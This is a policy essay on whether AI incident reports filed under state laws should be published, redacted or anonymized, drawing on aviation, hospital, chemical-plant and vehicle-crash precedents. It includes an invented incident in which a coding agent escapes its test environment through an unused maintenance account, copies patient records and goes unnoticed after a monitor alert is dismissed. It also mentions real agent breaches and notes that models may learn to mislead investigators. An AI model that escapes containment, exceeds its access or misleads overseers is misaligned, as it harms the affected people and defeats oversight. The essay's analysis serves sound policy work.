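CSET's "hybrid" refers only to who files reports, so it doesn't settle how much to publish. CSET wants all three channels because each misses something by itself. In American health care, for example, voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that researchers couldn't compare. The citizen channel would also help with the problem Flores described, since a company in Hugging Face's position could file a report even if the developer stayed silent.

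CSET proposes sending reports to an independent body and creating a separate agency to investigate the most significant incidents. That agency would look for the root cause, recommend safety measures and help educate the public. It would be better placed to write the lessons than the company involved, and it wouldn't have to take the company's account on trust, as NASA largely does with pilots. CSET also wants one national set of minimum requirements, which individual agencies could adapt, because inconsistent data is hard to combine. The three states have since adopted nearly the same definition of a critical safety incident, but their deadlines and offices differ, which is an early example of the inconsistency CSET wanted to avoid.

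European aviation already combines mandatory reporting with protection for the people who report. Under Regulation 376/2014, pilots, controllers, mechanics and certain other staff must report listed safety events within 72 hours, usually to their employer. The employer then has another 72 hours to notify the aviation authority. If the event reveals a safety risk, the employer must also send preliminary findings within 30 days and, normally, final ones within three months. SAFE's deadlines of 30 and 90 days are similar, but an airline must send its findings to a regulator and can't opt out.

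In return, authorities keep the names of the people involved out of their databases. Employers may not punish staff for what they report. Governments may not bring proceedings over inadvertent violations they learn of only through a report, although national criminal law still applies. People lose these protections for wilful misconduct, or for seriously disregarding an obvious risk in a way that no responsible professional would.

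This system gives the public less information than NASA's does. Each country must publish a yearly safety review with aggregated and anonymized information, and may also publish anonymized individual reports. The rules on access to the shared European database are also stricter than the EU's general law on access to documents.

An AI law that followed this pattern would require the developer to report and explain the incident, and would protect the engineer who had let the test continue and admitted it. It would have to bar the developer from firing the engineer over the report. But protecting engineers would do little for a company that feared a lawsuit, and its lawyers would still want to read the engineers' reports before they went to the authorities.

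## Does publication make companies and staff report less?

Engineers deciding whether to admit a mistake usually have different fears from lawyers deciding what the company should file. Engineers could lose their jobs, while lawyers worry about fines, lawsuits and bad publicity. Arguments about whether publication discourages reporting often consider only one of these groups but draw conclusions about both.

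### Who files, and what they fear

There are three kinds of filer: employees, who may report to their employer or an outside body; companies that report voluntarily, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done; and companies that must report by law and can be fined if they don't.

Companies and staff may fear punishment, which here means being fired, prosecuted, fined or sued over what a report admits. They may also fear publicity, because customers, journalists and competitors will read a published report. Publicity can lead to punishment, since a victim who reads the report may sue. But a confidential report can still get its author prosecuted, and a law could require publication while protecting the author from any penalty.

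Employees can usually stay silent at little risk, and a company that reports voluntarily can stop. A company with a legal duty to report has fewer options, but it can decide that an event falls below the threshold, write very little, or look less hard for incidents. The penalties may be too small to deter this. California's maximum fine for a large developer is $1 million per violation. If the company thought it had an even chance of being caught, the expected fine would be at most $500,000, or 0.1% of the $500 million revenue threshold for a "large" developer. Fear of publicity could therefore lead a company to report less even when the law requires it to report.

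The ideal test would change how public reports are, keep punishment the same, and compare the number of reports before and after. Two aviation cases come fairly close to this, and they suggest opposite answers.

### Denmark's reports become public, then secret

In the 1990s Danish pilots filed reports of safety problems with the country's Civil Aviation Administration, though they had no legal duty to do so. According to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), the press could obtain a report on request, and a pilot who had broken the rules could be prosecuted.

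In 1997 the freedom of information law forced the administration to reveal what was in the reports. Christensen (2007), the administration's director of quality and analysis, lists the consequences in the presentation *Learning from Incidents*: operators complained, the accident investigation board stopped giving the administration supplementary information, and the administration received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996.

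This is the best evidence that publicity reduces reporting, because the rules on punishment apparently stayed the same. But the evidence is only a few lines on a slide, with no totals and no comparison with another country, and the agency that presented it had since sought a secrecy law. Fear of publicity was also hard to separate from fear of punishment, because a Danish pilot whose report reached a newspaper had reason to worry about prosecution too.

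The chairman of the air traffic controllers' association then went on prime-time television to describe the obstacles to reporting, and parliament voted unanimously to change the law. From August 2001, reporting was mandatory, officials could not lawfully disclose a report, and prosecutors could not use it against the person who had filed it. GAIN Working Group E, a group of aviation safety specialists, adds that the person was also protected from disciplinary action. The protection applied only if the person filed within 72 hours and the event did not involve an accident, sabotage or negligence due to substance abuse.

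In the first two years, the number of flight reports was more than 75% higher than under the old system. The administration received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002, and Christensen gives an average of about 3,700 a year up to March 2007, so the increase lasted.

Air traffic controllers filed 15 reports in the year before the new system and 980 in its first year. The 15 earlier reports all seem to have been about losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, and reports of those rose to between 40 and 50. Most of the other 900 or so were probably about events that controllers had not previously reported at all, so the threefold increase in reports of losses of separation is a fairer comparison than the 65-fold increase in all reports.

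Secrecy can't be credited with the whole threefold increase either, because several other changes made at about the same time could also have increased reporting. Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, wrote to every controller and held extensive briefings, where controllers raised concerns about confidentiality and punishment. It set up a department of six investigators and recording specialists, let controllers file electronically, and told them what became of their reports. Failing to report also became an offence.

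A Dutch case gives some idea of how punishment alone affects reporting. In 1998 a Delta airliner abandoned its take-off at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, in poor visibility, after its pilots spotted another aircraft. Police prosecuted three controllers in 2000. An editorial in the aviation news outlet FlightGlobal cites what then happened to incident reporting at the Dutch air traffic agency as evidence that harsh punishment teaches people to avoid attention. According to Moxon, a journalist who covered a workshop on the problem, the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol blames such prosecutions for a "don't get caught" culture in which few people report. Nothing indicates that the Netherlands had also changed who could read the reports.

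Denmark also did not keep everything secret. The law requires the aviation authority to publish overview statistics twice a year, and from 2004 its annual anonymized report included analysis and the action it had taken. The confidential reports showed that runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle enters a runway when it shouldn't, were mainly a problem in leisure flying at one airport with a complicated layout. Officials ran a campaign, and recorded incursions in private aviation fell from 52 in 2003 to 9 in 2006. That drop could reflect less reporting rather than fewer incursions, but without the reports officials might not have known where the problem was.

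### The FAA opens its wildlife-strike database

Since 1990 the FAA has kept a database of aircraft collisions with birds and other animals, compiled from voluntary reports that it originally promised not to make public. In March 2009, two months after a US Airways jet hit a flock of geese and landed in the Hudson River, the agency proposed to protect the data from disclosure. Its notice, *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2009), warned of a "serious potential" that people would stop reporting if raw data could unfairly damage their reputations. The FAA also argued that outsiders would draw false comparisons between airports, because some reported much more thoroughly than others.

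The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, pressed for access, and the FAA gave up the plan within weeks. The FAA's decision, *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program; National Wildlife Aircraft Hazard Database* (2009), records 47 public comments, most of them against secrecy. The database opened on 24 April. Parts of it had already been public, but now anyone could read every field except a few private details such as phone numbers, according to AviationPros' *FAA Bird Strike Database Will Be Available to Public On Friday* (2009).

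When the FAA made its wildlife strike database public, it changed nothing else about reporting. Reporting stayed voluntary, and airports and airlines faced no punishment for reporting a strike before or after the change. "We thought when the database went public, people might stop reporting," Mike Begier, who coordinated the government's airport wildlife programme, told FlightGlobal (2009).

Reporting of wildlife strikes didn't stop after publication. The figures below come from the FAA's *Wildlife Strikes to Civil Aircraft in the United States, 1990–2024* (2025). The rates cover airliners and air taxis at 338 of the larger passenger airports. A movement is one take-off or landing.

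| Year | All reported strikes | Reported strikes per 100,000 movements | Damaging strikes per 100,000 movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 7,749 | 16.83 | 1.12 |
| 2008 | 7,638 | 16.63 | 1.13 |
| 2009 | 9,509 | 23.58 | 1.38 |
| 2010 | 9,898 | 22.81 | 1.33 |
| 2011 | 10,109 | 22.74 | 1.24 |
| 2013 | 11,408 | 23.53 | 1.11 |
| 2024 | 22,372 | 41.29 | 1.46 |

Total reports rose by 24% in 2009. The rate rose by 42%, partly because there were fewer flights, and has stayed above its 2008 level since.

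The increase doesn't show that opening the database led to more reporting. FlightGlobal reported 3,493 strikes in the first half of 2009, against 2,466 a year earlier. Every month was higher than the same month of 2008, including January to March, before the database opened. The Hudson landing is the obvious explanation, and Begier mentioned both the landing and the opening of the database. The rate barely changed over the next four years, then climbed again. The FAA attributes the later rise to easier electronic forms, outreach to airports and growing animal populations, among other things. In 2012 the agency also began requiring its own air traffic staff to report strikes.

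Some of the 2009 jump may reflect a real increase in strikes, since damaging strikes, which are harder to overlook, rose by 22% per movement that year. The share of all strikes that are reported is a better measure of reporting. Richard Dolbeer, a government wildlife scientist, estimated this share at 42% for 2004 to 2008 and 47% for 2009 to 2013, according to AviationPros' *Wildlife Strike Reporting Continues to Increase* (2015). The increase was modest, but the FAA had predicted a decline. AIN (2015), an aviation news service, reported that Dolbeer saw no need to make reporting mandatory because the voluntary reports were enough to track national trends. In a 2025 notice, the FAA still described the reports as voluntary and the database as public.

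It is unclear how far this applies to AI. Pilots have little reason to fear reporting a bird strike, since few people will blame them for it. A pilot who doesn't report a strike may not be able to hide it either, because mechanics find the dent and airport staff find the carcass. In 2024 the database received more than one type of report for 16% of strikes. When an agent misbehaves inside an AI company, people outside the company may never find out.

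I expect these differences explain much of the contrast with Denmark. Danish pilots were reporting their own possible violations and could be prosecuted if the reports became public, while American airports were reporting bird strikes and risked an unflattering comparison. Two cases can't establish a rule, but both fit the idea that publicity deters reporting mainly when it makes punishment more likely.

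### What hospital leaders expected

Hospitals are closer to AI companies in one respect, since their reports can admit fault and attract lawsuits. Weissman, Annas and colleagues (2005), in *Error Reporting and Disclosure Systems*, surveyed leaders of randomly selected hospitals about state systems for reporting medical errors. According to HealthDay, the survey covered 203 hospitals in six states, with interviews in 2002 and 2003. Massachusetts and Colorado required reports and made some of the information public. Pennsylvania and Florida required reports but kept them confidential. Georgia and Texas had no mandatory system at the time.

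Most of the leaders surveyed thought that mandatory public systems discouraged staff from reporting errors inside the hospital (69%) and encouraged lawsuits (79%), according to *Mandatory Error Reporting Discourages Disclosure of Information*, a news report on the survey. Some 73% expected such a system to have no effect on patient safety or to harm it. Leaders in the states with confidential systems also said they were more likely to report certain incidents than leaders in the states with public systems did, according to Relias Media's *Mandatory error reporting systems concern hospitals* (2005).

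The survey recorded opinions and didn't count reports. Executives have their own reasons to oppose publicity, and the 69% were predicting how other people, mostly doctors and nurses, would behave. Leaders in Georgia and Texas were judging a kind of system they didn't have. With only two states of each type, any difference between the types could also come from local courts, regulators or hospitals.

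Two details complicate the case for secrecy. Over 90% of the leaders said their hospital would report a serious injury to the state, but far fewer said it would report a moderate or minor one. If hospitals do act this way, fear of publicity probably matters more for near misses and small errors than for the deaths and injuries that AI laws concentrate on. Also, 22% of leaders in the two states with public reporting supported naming the hospital, against 4% to 6% elsewhere. Health Business Group's *Encouraging error reporting* (2005), a consultant's blog post, suggests that people may get used to public reporting. But those two states may have adopted it because their hospitals objected less to begin with.

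### What changed in each case

| Case | Who filed | Publicity | Punishment | What happened to reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, 1997 | Aviation staff and operators, voluntarily | Increased | No known change | Half the 1996 level by 1998 |
| Netherlands, 2000 | Air traffic controllers | No known change | Increased | Suffered, according to the air traffic agency |
| Denmark, 2001 | Aviation staff, under a new duty | Reduced | Reduced | Flight reports up by more than 75% |
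| US wildlife strikes, 2009 | Pilots, airports, airlines and others, voluntarily | Increased | No change | Up 24% in a year, for several reasons |
| US hospitals, 2002–2003 | Hospitals, under a duty in four of six states | Differed between states | May have differed too | Not counted |

None of these cases shows what happens when a government starts publishing reports that companies were already legally required to file. California's published collision reports for self-driving cars come closest, and companies still file them. But those reports were never confidential, so there is no earlier period to compare them with, and a crash on a public road is hard to hide.

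### What frontier AI reports can show

California's reporting law has been in force since January 2026, but it offers little evidence on this question because hardly any event qualifies. A spokesperson for the state's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. LawAI considers it far from clear that even the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the California, New York or Illinois law.

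If the state's first summary lists no incidents, there are at least four possible explanations: nothing serious happened, companies failed to notice an incident, they decided it fell below the threshold, or they broke the law by not reporting it. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. Confidentiality makes it harder to tell which explanation is right, because outsiders can't compare the reports with events they know about.

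Small numbers also make a drop in reporting harder to detect. If frontier developers normally filed an average of two critical reports a year, arriving at random, there would be about a 41% chance of one report or none in a given year, even if their behaviour never changed. If fear of publicity halved the average, that chance would rise to about 74%. Officials could therefore learn very little from one quiet year about whether companies had become less candid, and it could take them many years to be confident.

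Confidentiality doesn't guarantee that companies will report incidents. OpenAI failed to tell the EU's AI Office about the RubyGems incident, although unclear law may explain that better than fear does. LawAI adds that OpenAI has not said whether it told the office that its agent breached an Australian government health portal in June.

Publicity hasn't stopped companies from disclosing incidents either. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all publicized further incidents since the Hugging Face breach. But they did so while legislators and the press were asking questions, and nobody can calculate what share of their incidents they disclosed.

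Matias and Zhang argue that New York's RAISE Act gives some parties a reason to avoid reporting. Publication can't be the whole explanation, because the act already keeps the reports from the public. A filer may instead fear that the report will reach the attorney general, since the act gives no immunity for honest reports. Matias and Zhang propose cheaper reporting and stronger rules on conflicts of interest, which would make sense whether or not the public could read the reports.

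Frontier AI reporting also has a problem that aviation reporting doesn't. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour, can give the model an incentive to mislead testers and investigators. A company could then file a candid report that was still wrong.

Employees' willingness to speak up may matter more than the number of official filings. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents, though some of those people may have been customers. If staff stop raising problems, a company could miss incidents that its software doesn't detect, and so fail to report them. The Danish and Dutch cases both suggest that staff who raise problems should be protected from punishment, whatever the rules on publication.

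### An illustration with 100 incidents

The following numbers are invented to show how the trade-off works. Suppose 100 incidents occur that companies should report. Companies report either 80% or 50% of them, and the government publishes either 10% or 90% of the reports it receives.

| Reported | Share of reports published | Incidents officials learn about | Incidents the public learns about |
|---|---|---|---|
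| 80% | 10% | 80 | 8 |
| 80% | 90% | 80 | 72 |
| 50% | 10% | 50 | 5 |
| 50% | 90% | 50 | 45 |

If publication doesn't affect reporting, as its advocates hope, the public learns about 64 more incidents and officials still receive all 80 reports. If publication cuts the number of reports to 50, the public still learns about 37 more incidents, but officials learn about 30 fewer. If companies withhold reports because they fear punishment, a government could keep nearly everything secret and still receive only 50 reports.

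Whether publication is worth a loss of reports depends on how much one values public knowledge. Give one point for every incident officials know about, and a further *w* points for every incident the public knows about too. The confidential system, with 80 reports and 10% published, scores 80 + 8*w*. An open system that receives *R* reports and publishes 90% of them scores *R* + 0.9*wR*. The two are equal when:

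*R* = (80 + 8*w*) / (1 + 0.9*w*)

| Value of public knowledge (*w*) | Reports the open system needs | Loss of reports at which it stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 58 | 28% |
| 1 | 46 | 42% |
| 2 | 34 | 57% |

Someone who cared only about what the public learns would accept a fall from 80 reports to 9, but someone who cared only about what officials learn wouldn't accept any fall. If reports halved, as they did in Denmark, publication would be worthwhile only if *w*, the value of public knowledge of an incident relative to officials' knowledge of it, was above about 1.4. If reports held steady or rose, as they did for wildlife strikes, any positive *w* would be enough.

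The calculation treats every report as equally useful, which favors the case for publication. Companies would probably hold back the reports that embarrassed them most, and those may be the most useful. A company could also file as many reports as before but leave out the causes of incidents, and the count would not show that loss.

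## Do published details help attackers, and can redaction remove the danger?

Even if publicity never made anyone report less, a company could have a good reason to withhold some details. A full account of how an AI system got past its safeguards might help someone make it happen again. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of danger an information hazard, which he defines as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

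Bostrom describes about thirty types. Four matter most for incident reports:

- a data hazard, where specific details are dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen
- an idea hazard, where the general idea is dangerous without the details, sometimes because it proves that something is possible
- an attention hazard, where people could already find the information but a publication points them to it
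- an embarrassment hazard, where disclosure damages someone's reputation

Bostrom treats embarrassment as a real harm. It can cost a firm billions of dollars, and it can stifle frank discussion, as one study found after the US Federal Reserve began publishing transcripts of its policy meetings. But it mainly harms the company itself, while a data hazard threatens other people. Bostrom also warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests. He doesn't try to estimate how common or serious each hazard is.

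In a 2012 software security study, *Before We Knew It*, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș of Symantec searched records from 11 million computers for attacks on flaws that nobody had yet made public. They found 18 such flaws, which attackers had exploited for 312 days on average before disclosure. After disclosure, the volume of attacks on a flaw rose by as much as 100,000 times. Some of that rise probably reflects better detection, since defenders also learn what to look for. Still, publishing a flaw clearly can attract attackers, though those who already know about it can exploit it even if it stays secret.

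### Which fields could help someone repeat an incident

An incident report can be much less specific than a notice about a software flaw. How dangerous the report is depends on the field and on whether the company has fixed the problem.

| Field | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Rarely helps an attacker; may reveal a slow response | No change |
| System | Attention hazard, because it shows attackers where to look | Low if every copy has the repair |
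| What happened | Data hazard if it includes the method; sometimes an idea hazard even in outline | Low for this system, but the method may work on others |
| Harm | Mostly embarrassing; can prove that an attack works | Mostly embarrassing |
| Cause | A technical fault may help an attacker; a manager's bad decision rarely does | Mostly embarrassing |
| Safeguards that failed | Data hazard | Low if the company has replaced them |
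| Repair | Attention hazard if it shows what is still open | Low |

It makes little sense to hide or publish whole fields. In the "cause" field, for example, a register can disclose that a manager postponed an inspection without revealing what the inspection would have found.

It is also harder to tell when a problem has been fixed in an AI model than in most software. If a model runs only on a company's own servers, the company can change it for all users at once, but may not know whether the change covers every variation of the problem. If it has blocked only the version it saw, a detailed report could help someone find another. An official who relied on the company's word that the problem was fixed might therefore publish too early. However, a company could also use this uncertainty as an excuse to claim that no problem is ever fully fixed.

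### The 1999 law on chemical plants

Congress faced a similar problem with chemical plants in the late 1990s. Under the Clean Air Act, about 15,000 plants had to send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a risk management plan. Each plan included an estimate of how far a worst-case accidental release could spread and how many people lived within that distance. The EPA had intended to post the plans online. The FBI and others objected that terrorists could search a national database for the plants where an attack would kill the most people.

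The Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act, signed on 5 August 1999, exempted the worst-case analyses from freedom-of-information requests for a year. In that time officials had to study the risks and benefits of access and write lasting rules. The rules they issued in August 2000 set up at least 50 federal reading rooms with these conditions:

- visitors show identification and sign in
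- they may read the analyses for up to ten plants a month, anywhere in the country, as well as those for plants that could affect the area where they live or work
- they may take notes but not make copies

The law also barred officials from publishing national or statewide rankings based on the analyses. Plants could still release their own analyses and generally had to explain them at a public meeting.

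The rest of each plan remained public, including the chemicals a plant held, its safety measures and its accidents over the previous five years. So Congress restricted descriptions of hypothetical disasters but left information about real accidents at named plants public. California, New York and Illinois do nearly the opposite with AI. They require large developers to publish summaries of the catastrophic risks they have assessed, but keep reports of critical incidents from the public.

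Reading rooms suited this danger because a terrorist learns fairly little from one plant's analysis but could use a searchable list of 15,000 to choose a target. Bostrom makes the general point that an adversary has countless ways to do harm and benefits from anything that narrows the search. Limits on copying and monthly visits slow that search. They would protect an AI incident report much less, because the dangerous part may be a single paragraph that a visitor could write down in a minute. For AI, a reading room would be more useful to researchers who want to look for patterns across many reports with the method already removed.

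The division between sensitive and public data worked poorly. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the EPA took the rest of the plans off its website too, although the law hadn't restricted them. The restrictions also missed some sensitive data. Until 2004, the EPA required each plan's executive summary to describe the worst case briefly, and the reading-room rules didn't cover the summaries. Nobody can say whether the law prevented an attack, because there would be no record of an abandoned one.

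### Announcing a weakness without naming it

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI warned the public that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies withheld nearly everything an attacker would want. They had to decide how much to disclose, as someone writing an incident report does, although this wasn't an incident because no AI system had caused harm or crossed a limit.

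In the joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) posted on its website, the companies disclosed that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. They didn't disclose the names of the algorithms, their own methods or the exact dates of discovery. They had told the government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

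This approach works unusually well in cryptography because people can protect themselves without knowing what is broken. An organisation that switches to the new standards is protected whichever older algorithm is weak, and both companies plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027. AI incidents seldom have a universal fix. A company told only that "some agents can escape some test environments" wouldn't know what to change.

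The announcement still created an idea hazard, because rivals and hostile governments now know that there is something to find and that an AI model can find it. The companies accepted this risk because they thought secrecy would not last. They noted that American labs are not the only ones doing research, and that slowing legitimate work won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. That seems reasonable, particularly because defenders need time to replace cryptography in many systems.

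But partial disclosure also caused confusion. On 2 December the National Security Agency called the discoveries a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information. The same day, it and two other federal bodies said in a joint notice that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets. Bitcoin owners, for example, couldn't tell from the joint notice whether the mathematics behind bitcoin's signatures was affected. Bostrom notes that partial information is sometimes the source of danger, and that the best response may then be to provide more. Here, naming a safe algorithm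 might have calmed people at little risk, although each algorithm ruled out would also have narrowed an attacker's search.

The missing dates are harder to assess. A discovery date doesn't normally help attackers, but this timeline might have shown how much effort the work took. It would also have let readers check the companies' claim that they reported the weaknesses "promptly". Outsiders can't tell whether the dates were left out for one of these reasons or both.

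Anthropic had published much more in July, when the risk was lower. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) named its two targets and described the attacks on them. The targets were HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The two announcements suggest a sensible rule, which is to publish an attack method when nobody depends on the system it breaks and withhold it when many people do.

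### What California and Illinois let companies black out

Illinois has nearly the same rules as California for redacting published safety documents. A developer may cut only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law, and it must keep the removed text for five years. It must also say what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information. For example, a developer might explain that, to protect its cybersecurity, it cut two paragraphs on how it monitors agents.

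Neither state requires an official to approve redactions in advance, so the company initially decides what is "necessary". The five-year rule lets someone check the company's reasons later. If a company claimed that a passage would help hackers, but the passage actually described a quarrel between managers, the attorney general could use the original as evidence.

In Illinois, the company's independent auditor will at least see the full text and must check whether the redactions stay within the limits set by the Illinois General Assembly's act. An auditor who found that a company had hidden something only because it was awkward should therefore report it, though the company may redact the published copy of the audit on the same grounds. Illinois will require companies to publish reports on new models from 2027 and a longer safety framework from 2028.

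These redaction rules don't apply to reports of critical safety incidents, which both states exempt from disclosure entirely. A developer that described an agent's escape in its published framework would have to explain every cut, but if it described the same escape in an incident report, the public would receive neither the text nor a reason for withholding it. The Illinois act also sets no retention period for incident reports or the records behind them. The legislatures evidently thought that companies and officials could separate dangerous passages from harmless ones in a safety framework, which is much longer and more technical than a "short and plain statement" of an incident, so they could have required the same for incident reports.

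### Tesla's hidden crash narratives

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, has required companies to report automated-driving crashes since 2021, and it publishes the individual reports with some redactions. The requirement covers companies that make or operate self-driving vehicles, and makers of driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a human stays responsible. The current rules, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. They require a company to report a severe crash within five days of learning about it, and many lesser crashes involving self-driving systems by the middle of the next month.

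A company may claim only three of the form's fields as confidential business information. A federal judge considered similar information when The Washington Post sued for Tesla's records. *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (Mealey's, 2026) reports the outcome.

| Field | How a company hides it | What the judge decided in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the driving system | Ticks a box, and the form hides the answer | Confidential, because release would cause competitive harm |
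| Whether the vehicle was operating in conditions the system was designed for | Ticks a box, and the form hides the answer | NHTSA had not shown that release would cause harm |
| Narrative of the crash | Ticks a box and puts brackets around each passage | Confidential, because release would cause competitive harm |

Tesla's argument for withholding the data had little to do with security. According to The Drive, Tesla said competitors could use the data to "assess the efficacy" of its hardware and software. Customers might want to assess the same thing. This makes competitive harm an awkward reason to hide safety records, because information that leads people to buy a safer car harms the company that makes the less safe one.

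NHTSA tells companies to tailor their confidentiality claims narrowly to specific information. But for most of a year, Tesla was the only operator of self-driving vehicles that hid every narrative in full, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. Researchers could still see how severe each crash was, how the car had been moving, what damage it suffered, whether the air bags had gone off, and some information about the road surface and the scene, but they mostly couldn't tell why the crash had happened.

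In May 2026 Tesla released all 17 narratives, covering crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026. Most of the crashes were not the driving system's fault, though Electrek found some concerning. Several of the cars were standing still when another vehicle hit them, and the average speed was 5.9 miles per hour, according to the newsletter EVwire. In at least two crashes, a person was driving the car remotely, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

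The redactions had therefore misled people in more than one direction. Someone counting crashes might have blamed the software for collisions that other drivers caused, and not known that Tesla's remote drivers were crashing too. Tesla might well have looked better if it had published the narratives from the beginning. It released them all voluntarily soon after a judge had accepted the argument that other Tesla crash records contained valuable commercial secrets. It is hard to see why the company would do that if the narratives contained such secrets.

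Consumer Reports (2026), the product-testing nonprofit, asked NHTSA in May to treat the details of a crash on a public road as confidential "rarely, if ever", though it accepted that some technical specifications might be trade secrets. It also pointed out that an unredacted database would still miss crashes that companies don't hear about. Ford learned of one fatal crash involving its driver-assistance system two weeks later, from a social media post.

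NHTSA kept the order as it was. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), it replied that federal law prevents it from releasing confidential business information. It promised to keep reviewing what companies had marked confidential to see whether it could release more. The public files, which NHTSA updates monthly, leave out whatever a company claims is confidential, so a claim can take effect before anyone has judged it. A company must send a letter supporting each claim, and NHTSA can reject the claim. The order runs until April 2028, and the agency plans to turn it into a permanent regulation.

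For the other fields, NHTSA's approach is a good model for AI reporting. The order tells companies in advance that the agency intends to publish these fields and gives no assurance of confidentiality. That weakens any later claim under the federal exemption for business information, which can depend on such an assurance. NHTSA could do this fairly easily because police reports already contain much of the same information. No police report covers what an AI agent did inside a company's test environment, so removing the narrative from an AI incident report would leave outsiders with far less information.

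### One report, redacted two ways

The company, model and events below are invented. The middle column removes only what could help someone exploit the weakness before the company has fixed it everywhere. The last column also removes what would embarrass the company.

| Field | Full report | Redacted for security | Redacted for security and reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Began 3 March. Staff noticed on 19 March. Ended 21 March. | Began 3 March. Staff noticed on 19 March. Ended 21 March. | (removed) Ended 21 March. |
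| System | Harrow 3, Northgate AI's coding agent, in an internal test. | Harrow 3, Northgate AI's coding agent, in an internal test. | (removed) coding agent, in an internal test. |
| What happened | The agent left its test environment through an unused maintenance account and copied files from Calder Medical, a hospital supplier. | The agent left its test environment through (removed) and copied files from Calder Medical, a hospital supplier. | The agent left its test environment (removed). |
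| Harm | The files held records of 2,140 patients. Northgate knows of no misuse. | The files held records of 2,140 patients. Northgate knows of no misuse. | (removed) Northgate knows of no misuse. |
| Cause | A manager twice postponed the yearly check of old accounts to keep to a launch date. | A manager twice postponed the yearly check of (removed) to keep to a launch date. | (removed) |
| Safeguards that failed | A monitor raised an alert about the copying on 4 March. Staff closed it without investigating. The monitor does not watch maintenance accounts. | A monitor raised an alert about the copying on 4 March. Staff closed it without investigating. (removed) | A monitor raised an alert (removed). |
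| Repair | Northgate fixed the server on 21 March. Two others have the same fault until 30 April. | Northgate fixed the server on 21 March. (removed) | Northgate fixed the server on 21 March. (removed) |

The security version needs only four cuts, three of which remove the same fact, the forgotten account, from different fields. An official who removed it from "what happened" but missed it under "cause" would have given attackers a strong hint, much as the chemical plants' summaries repeated what the reading rooms were supposed to protect. Northgate could restore all four passages after 30 April.

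The other cuts in the last column were never about security, so the repair would not remove the reason for them. Every sentence that remains is true, but together they are misleading. A reader would probably assume that the alert led staff to the problem and that they fixed it quickly, when they dismissed the alert and the copying continued for another 17 days.

Northgate might defend a few of these cuts under the rules for published safety documents in California or Illinois. For instance, it could call the model's version a trade secret, since the ruling on Tesla's version data shows that such claims can succeed. But it would struggle to find a permitted reason for hiding the dismissed alert. The 2,140 patients might want to watch for fraud. They could recognise themselves in the security version if they knew their hospital used Calder Medical, but they could not tell from the last version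 that anyone had copied their records.

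## Can reports be anonymized when only a few companies file them?

The yearly summaries in California, New York and Illinois must be anonymized, which takes more than deleting company names. If an official deleted only "Northgate AI" from the invented report above, readers could still look up who makes the coding agent Harrow 3. If the official also deleted the agent's name, readers could search the news for a hospital supplier that lost patient records in March.

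### Why deleting a name may not be enough

*k-Anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) describes the classic demonstration that removing names from records doesn't always hide who they describe. A Massachusetts commission that bought health insurance for state employees gave researchers the medical records of about 135,000 employees and relatives, without their names. Sweeney bought the Cambridge voter list for $20 and compared the two. Six Cambridge voters had the same birth date as the governor, William Weld. Three of them were men, and of those only Weld lived in his ZIP code, so Sweeney could identify his medical records.

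Birth date, sex and ZIP code form a quasi-identifier, a set of details that together can identify someone, usually because they also appear in a public list. Sweeney's remedy, k-anonymity, requires every combination of those details in a release to appear in at least *k* records. With *k* = 5, someone who knew Weld's details would find at least five matching patients and couldn't tell which was the governor.

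*A-COMPASS* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of anonymity, describes two basic ways to anonymize data. Generalization replaces a precise value with a broader one, such as a birth date with a birth year. Suppression removes the value. In tables of totals, statisticians often suppress small counts by leaving blank any number below a threshold such as three or five.

Sweeney assumes that each record belongs to a different person, but one AI company can file several reports. Five matching reports could all come from the same company, and the match would then not hide that company's identity. For an AI summary, *k* should therefore be the number of companies that could have filed a given report.

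Even a large *k* can fail to keep sensitive information private. *A-COMPASS* distinguishes identity disclosure, where a reader works out whose record it is, from attribute disclosure, where a reader learns something sensitive about someone. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) gives the standard example of attribute disclosure, in which everyone who matches a description has the same illness. If a state published a list of eight developers and a summary showing that eight developers had reported incidents, readers would know that every developer on the list had reported one.

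### Who could have filed

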